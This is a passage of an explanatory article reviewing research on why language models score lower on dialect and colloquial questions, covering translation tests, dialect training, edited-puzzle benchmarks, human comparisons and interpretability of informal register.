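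This test is imperfect because the model that may have misread the question also writes the translation. If GPT-4o misses the instruction to name a function, its standard English version will probably leave the instruction out too. Rephrasing also gives the model more room to work through a problem, which may be why it helped even when the question was already in standard English. Some of the improvement on AAVE may have the same cause.

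Altakrori and colleagues translated Arabic exam questions with Google Translate, which avoids the first problem because the tested models didn't write the translations. Translating dialect into English raised scores by an average of 5.6 points, but much of that gain came from models that are better at English than at Arabic. Qwen3-4B gained 27.4 points and Mistral 7B gained 17.9, and both score at least 24 points higher on the original English questions than on the standard Arabic ones. Without these two models, the average gain is 3.6 points.

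Translating into standard Arabic tests the dialect's effect better, because the models then answer in the same variety as in the standard test. Altakrori and colleagues translated from dialect into English and then into standard Arabic. This raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with a gap of 4.2 points between dialect and standard Arabic.

The translation introduces errors of its own, so this result doesn't rule out the dialect as the problem. When Google translated the standard Arabic questions into English, models scored 5.6 points lower than on the original English questions. That difference is larger than the gap the translation was supposed to close, though some of it may reflect memorised English questions. The results by dialect also suggest that the benefit of removing the dialect and the harm from translation errors cancel out. Moroccan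 and Syrian, which had the largest gaps, gained 1.1 and 0.9 points from translation into standard Arabic, while Emirati, which had the smallest, lost 0.6. Translating the standard Arabic questions into English and back would show how much the process itself lowers accuracy.

A more direct approach is to ask the model what the dialect words mean. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about expressions used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one question, someone remembers enjoying a cup of "踢球" in a coffee shop as a child. The words literally mean "kick a ball", but in Singapore and Malaysia they can also mean the chocolate drink Milo. A model that replies about playing football in the shop has missed the local meaning.

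For questions from four of the regions, Zheng and colleagues also had GLM-4-32B, a Chinese model, explain the regional terms. These are the published figures for three of them:

| Region | Terms explained correctly when the answer was right | Terms explained correctly when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 81.9% | 50.6% |
| Taiwan | 84.4% | 59.3% |
| Singapore | 69.3% | 40.0% |

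Misunderstood words are part of the problem, since the model explained the regional terms much less accurately when its answer was wrong. But even then, it explained them correctly 40–59% of the time. The mainland questions contained an average of almost three regional terms, so the model may have understood the terms separately but failed to combine them. Some questions also depend on local customs. Others have several right answers, and the model must select all of them to score.

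Zheng and colleagues also rewrote regional expressions in formal standard Chinese, but they used these versions to compare a model's internal representations, not its accuracy. Their results therefore don't show how much the regional wording lowers accuracy. RegioZH's questions are also deliberately about local expressions, so vocabulary matters more than in an arithmetic problem rewritten in dialect. Still, the results show that a model can have the right meaning for the words and get the answer wrong.

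### Does training on dialect text help?

If models do badly because they have seen too little dialect, training them on more of it should help. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (*DiaLLM*, 2026) further trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which covers national varieties such as Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and answers. They tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks in standard English, and VALUE, which has the same kind of tasks in AAVE generated by rules.

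| Model and stage | Standard English | AAVE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 |
| after dialect text | 59.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 |
| after fine-tuning | 64.0 | 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 |
| after dialect text | 46.6 | 38.8 | 7.8 |
| after fine-tuning | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| after dialect text | 50.6 | 42.3 | 8.3 |
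| after fine-tuning | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 |

The gap narrowed for all three models, but in two of them this was mostly because their standard English scores fell. Llama ended up barely better on AAVE and 3.6 points worse on standard English, while Gemma became much worse at both. Only Qwen made a large gain on AAVE, with its score rising by 15 points during fine-tuning, compared with 5 points on standard English. The fine-tuning contained no deliberate dialect. The earlier dialect text may have prepared Qwen to benefit from the fine-tuning, or the fine-tuning may have taught it to answer in the form the test requires. Painter and colleagues' table can't separate these explanations, because it includes no model that received the same fine-tuning without the dialect text.

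Painter and colleagues also fine-tuned separate copies on answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. AAVE scores were higher than after ordinary fine-tuning for Llama (45.4–48.3) and Gemma (48.9–50.6) but lower for Qwen (52.9–58.3). The two kinds of fine-tuning used different data, so the dialect may not explain the difference.

The choice of dialect text may also matter. The corpus is mainly formal and semi-formal text, such as legal proceedings and academic writing, so it contains little of the casual phrasing in ReDial. Training on regional text also had mixed effects in other languages. It seemed to narrow the gap in Basque, but the South-East Asian models still had large gaps in Indonesian.

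*The Dialect Tax* offers a possible reason why training on standard text carries over poorly to dialect. It calculated how learning from a given question would change the weights of nine models, without training them. The changes for the standard and AAVE versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. Two unrelated questions in standard English scored 0.57. A model might therefore learn less about an AAVE question from its standard counterpart than their shared meaning would suggest. But a standard question and a copy with 15% of its characters missing scored 0.36, so the measure may mostly reflect unusual spelling. To test whether exposure to dialect closes the gap, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one on dialect and the other on an equal amount of similar standard text.

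## Does a gap show that models match patterns instead of reasoning?

Some researchers treat a drop in accuracy after rewording as a sign that a model matches familiar patterns without working out what a question means. Applied to colloquial language, the argument runs like this:

1. The standard and colloquial versions of a question mean the same thing.
2. A system that reasons from meaning answers both versions alike.
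3. The model answers fewer of the colloquial versions correctly.
4. So the model relies on surface form, such as familiar words and phrasing, and not on meaning.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. On ReDial, models kept almost nine-tenths of their average accuracy when the questions were in AAVE. A system that only recognised standard phrasing should have lost far more. A gap of this size can show at most that wording affects some of a model's answers.

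"Pattern matching" is also a loose term. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, nearly everything a model does with language is pattern matching. Applying the knowledge that heavy objects break toes would count too. The argument therefore needs a narrower sense, in which a model responds to features of the wording that are irrelevant to the answer. The paper also argues that models form abstractions that depend on meaning, though it doesn't extend this claim to every kind of reasoning.

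*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) found that models can also follow text that looks like gibberish to people, by filtering out the noise and inferring the meaning from the remaining words. That is hard to explain if models respond only to familiar phrasing.

### Did the model misread the question or reason badly?

The premises are also open to doubt. Some rewrites change the meaning, and the strongest models have almost no gap on some tests. Even when a rewrite keeps the meaning and the gap is real, the gap may occur because the model doesn't fully understand the colloquial version.

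A model can misinterpret a problem and still reason soundly from that interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, applied one limit of 1,000 plays to two DVDs combined, and its arithmetic was correct under that reading.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate misreading from faulty reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems in ten languages. The model reasons mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. It solved 96.5% of the easiest problems in English but only 29.3% in Swahili. The researchers then left the Swahili question in place and inserted a correct English translation at the start of the model's reasoning, worded as the model's own understanding of the question. This raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 88.0%. Across three levels of difficulty, the translation closed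 75–87% of the gap between Swahili and English.

Kang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from failing to understand the question. This is convincing for Swahili, but it doesn't settle how the model reasons. Translation also restores the English wording, so a model that had merely learned to match English phrasing would recover too. Misreading may also explain less of a dialect gap, since a small model probably understands much more AAVE than Swahili. When Lin and colleagues' models rephrased the AAVE questions in standard English themselves, their accuracy didn't fully recover.

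To see which errors would count against reasoning, imagine a model that has answered 100 four-option questions correctly in standard language. It now answers the colloquial versions. In a separate conversation it restates each one in standard language, and people who know both varieties check the restatements. These counts are invented:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Restated correctly | 76 | 8 |
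| Restated wrongly | 4 | 12 |

The model lost 20 points, but in 12 of its 20 errors it also gave a wrong restatement. Those 12 errors are probably failures to understand the wording, and they are little evidence about the model's reasoning.

The possible evidence against reasoning is the eight questions that the model restated correctly but answered wrongly, because it could recover their meaning and still changed its answer. Some of these errors may be due to chance. If the model also gets 4% of the standard versions wrong when it answers them again, we would expect about three such errors among the 84 questions it restated correctly, which leaves about five to explain.

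The model restated 16 questions wrongly but still answered four of them correctly, which is what guessing would produce with four options per question. If it had answered 12 correctly, it would be finding right answers without understanding the questions, perhaps from the options alone or because it had memorised the items. The 76 successes don't prove that it reasoned either, because it could have found those answers in the same ways.

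A model that restates a question correctly may still have misread it when answering. Researchers can check by giving the model its own restatements of the eight questions in a new conversation. If it answers most of them correctly, the colloquial wording probably affected its original answers. If it still fails, the restatements may have lost something that the checkers missed.

### Competence and performance

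Even the five remaining errors wouldn't prove that the model can't reason about those questions. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do under ideal conditions (competence) from how well it does on a particular occasion (performance). A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applied this distinction to machines.

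Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply it to language models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a high score overstates what a model can do, but rarely that a low score understates it. Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways in which a low score can hide an ability:

- The test may require an extra skill. A model asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better may choose wrongly, even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.
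- The model may not get enough computation. One experimental model can process a question for more or fewer rounds before it answers. On a WinoGrande item about glow sticks that don't fit into jars, it preferred the wrong answer after a few rounds and the right one after more.
- Another process may interfere. Small models trained on a kind of arithmetic learned a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier still lowered their scores on new problems.

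Understanding dialect could count as an extra skill, because knowing what "cop a fishing pole" means differs from working out the quickest order for some errands. But GPT-4o's planning results in AAVE look more like the result of too little computation. Its score more than doubled when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the original score understated what it could do.

This defence can excuse any failure, so it is credible only if it names an obstacle and removing that obstacle raises the score. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning did raise its score on planning questions. The same request slightly lowered the older GPT-4's overall AAVE score, so a lack of written reasoning can't explain that model's gap. The defence is also irrelevant to fairness, because an ability that a model shows only in standard language is of little use to someone who asks in dialect.

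Competence is hard to measure directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that the probabilities a model assigns to text reflect its competence, while its replies to prompts reflect its performance. Measuring probabilities may work for grammar, but unusual spellings distort the probabilities of colloquial answer options.

Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between models and people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often get instructions and practice questions, while models get neither. Giving ChatGPT solved examples, which serve as practice, narrowed its gap on COPAL-ID.

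### When a small edit changes the answer

A model can also show no gap without reasoning. It may recognise a memorised question despite the new wording, which is why Hu and colleagues also tested newly written problems. It may also ignore details that matter.

Suppose two cars are 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour. They meet after 300 / (60 + 70), or about 2.3 hours. A model that always divides the distance by the sum of the speeds will get this right in both standard language and dialect, but it will give the same answer if the cars drive away from each other and never meet. Exposing this mistake takes a small edit that changes the correct answer, which an invariance test doesn't make.

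The cars come from RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They had 17 people collect simple puzzles that leading models could already solve, mostly brain teasers and children's problems. The same people then changed as few words as possible so that each puzzle needed a completely different solution, and moderators checked every pair. There are 158 pairs of text problems. The models, released in 2024 and early 2025, answered each problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. These are some of the average scores:

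| | Original | Edited | Edited, told to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 27.9% |

The last column gives the results of a test of whether the models took the edits for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user meant. The prompt told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. Measured against scores on the original problems without that instruction, the average drop only shrank from 52.0 to 46.9 points. Showing the models five other edited problems with their solutions raised o1's score to 43.9%.

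Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite familiar solutions instead of reasoning. A drop of more than 50 points is much stronger evidence for that than a dialect gap of five or ten. Large drops were more likely, though, because the collectors chose original problems that models could solve. The set also includes 32 edited problems with no solution, which models rarely recognised as unsolvable. These explain little of o1's drop, because without them it would still score only about 34% on the edited problems. A bigger limitation is that Yan and colleagues tested only models, although brain teasers often trick people too.

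Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and still leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
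|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem persists in models newer than those of early 2025. All nine did worse on the edited riddles than on the originals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% across both sets. In most of their errors on the edited riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

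Memorisation seems to contribute to the gap. When given the first 40% of each original riddle, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the edited version.

That is clearly a response to familiar form, but it may also be interference, in which a recalled answer displaces reasoning the model could have done. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended thinking and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Extended thinking might have helped, although in RoR-Bench the reasoning models did no better on the edited problems than several non-reasoning models.

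### When the question takes another form

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on seven variants of each of 1,600 English and Chinese commonsense questions in the style of HellaSwag. Qwen-Max drafted the variants and people checked them. In one original question, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The model has to choose what she does next, and the right answer is that she lifts the weight over her head.

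One variant rephrases the scene and the right ending. In others, the question is what probably happened before, why she lifted the weight, what order the sentences belong in, or what she will not do. In another, she changes her mind, which makes a different ending correct. In the last, she has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout, so none of the endings fits.

Li and colleagues tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are averages over both languages:

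| | Original questions | Seven variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% |

Li and colleagues take the difference between people and models as evidence that models lack a true understanding of commonsense knowledge. But plain rephrasing, the variant most like a colloquial rewording, was among the easiest. A model could therefore do well on a test of colloquial language and still fail on a different kind of question that tests the same knowledge.

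Questions with "not" were the hardest. Models averaged only 9% on them, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they consistently favored wrong answers. They may have ignored the "not", but the published example suggests another cause. The question ends with "The lady will not", and the right option begins with "swings", which is ungrammatical there. Two of the wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which are grammatical. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each option's text, so a model could process the negation correctly and still assign a higher probability to a grammatical wrong answer, whereas people can easily overlook the mismatch.

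Other results also suggest that the low scores understate what the models can do. With chain of thought in English and three solved examples, the open models' average over all variants rose from about 45% to 65%. In this setup, the models wrote out their answers instead of being scored by probability, so part of the improvement may come from the change in scoring.

### People make some of the same mistakes

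The people tested in HellaSwag-Pro were very consistent, but people aren't consistent about everything. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against judging models by an inflated picture of human ability, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". If people also change their answers when irrelevant details change, then either people don't reason or reasoning doesn't require giving equivalent questions the same answer.

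Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models the same kind of everyday questions about cause and effect. Each of the 433 questions has two options for filling in a blank, which is either the outcome of an event or its cause. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

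People averaged 71%, about the same as Gemma 4 31B, the best of the open models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

Small changes in content led both people and models to make mistakes. When the question was about coffee on the table, 79% of people chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. Both people and models were also more likely to answer that knocking over an empty teapot had made the table wet than that knocking over an empty jar had. Gemma 4 12B matched people best. It was right only 61% of the time, but its results across 22 groups of questions had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

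Inattention alone doesn't explain why people made these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote justifications for them.

Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation for why people found some compass questions harder than others doesn't fit their results. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it's still north of him. People found this harder than the same question about Chicago. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where we don't usually think in compass directions. If so, questions about left, right, front and behind should be easier for nearby objects than for distant ones. They write in their discussion that this was the case, but their results show the opposite, with 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant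 ones.

### Which parts of the model cause the likeness?

Studdiford and Lupyan then studied the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each question, they made three edits that changed the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three that didn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They copied a head's activity from the edited question into the model's processing of the original and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They classed a head as content-sensitive if this effect was larger for the edits that left the answer the same, and as abstraction-sensitive if it was larger for the edits that changed the answer.

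Next they switched off groups of attention heads in Gemma 4 12B. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they examined.

They conclude that people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They don't regard this as a defect, because everyday problems usually depend on specifics that an abstract rule would leave out. They also don't deny that people and models have abstract knowledge. On this view, a gap can be evidence of pattern matching without being evidence against reasoning, because everyday reasoning is largely pattern matching.

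The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it mainly explains why models resemble people, including in their mistakes. Heads that respond to irrelevant content are a likely source of the mistakes it causes, so removing them should make the model less like people, regardless of how it produces correct answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also found that removing content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Content-sensitive heads also tend to come earlier in the model, where a disruption can affect every later step.

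The most accurate models are a bigger problem for the general claim. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes, but Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect how the models avoided them. The researchers think it more likely that these models have learned when to use suitable abstractions than that their representations are more abstract overall, but they have no direct evidence.

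People can also recognize on reflection that a painting doesn't move when Ali turns around, which suggests that some of their errors reflect performance rather than a lack of competence. Some answers marked wrong may not be errors at all. A reader who learns that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably assume that he is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. When more than 99% of people reject the official answer, the question is at least ambiguous. COPA avoids this problem because its answer key is based on human agreement.

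The study also changed the content of the questions, not their register or dialect. It shows that people can respond differently to questions with the same logical structure, which weakens the claim that any reasoner would treat them alike. But on COPAL-ID, people familiar with Jakartan culture did equally well in standard and colloquial Indonesian. So far, the defence that people show such gaps too is much better supported for changes of content than for changes of register.

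### Do models separate register from content?

If a model could represent a question's wording separately from its meaning, it could reason about the meaning alone. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for a representation of informal register in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret.

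Researchers collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that use the same word literally or as slang, such as "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They then ranked the model's internal features by how much more often they were active on the slang uses. At the deeper of the two layers studied, 10 of the top 100 features for each language were the same in all three. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the average overlap was less than one feature. But 210 features appeared in the top 100 of only one language, so most of the features the model uses to recognise slang are specific to one language.

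The shared features also affect what the model writes. Kialy and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while Gemma completed sentences. Gemma continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun" when the features were weakened and "LIT last night!" when they were strengthened. Adjusting the features also changed the formality of text in six languages that the researchers hadn't used to find them, including Japanese and Amharic. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.62) with human ratings.

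Kialy and colleagues argue that the model has an abstract representation of informality and doesn't just match surface patterns. The transfer to other languages is good evidence for that, but not for a separation between register and content. The features may partly track meaning or approval, since "fire" as slang is praise and means something different from a literal fire. The researchers acknowledge this and doubt that a strict separation is possible, because part of being informal is choosing to express different meanings and feelings.

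They also studied slang in sentences rather than in questions with right answers, so we don't know whether strengthening the informal features would change Gemma's answer to a COPA question. It shouldn't if the model represents register separately from content. Al Kautsar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B has a dialect gap in Arabic, so representing informality in a general way evidently isn't enough to make a model's answers independent of the variety used in the question.
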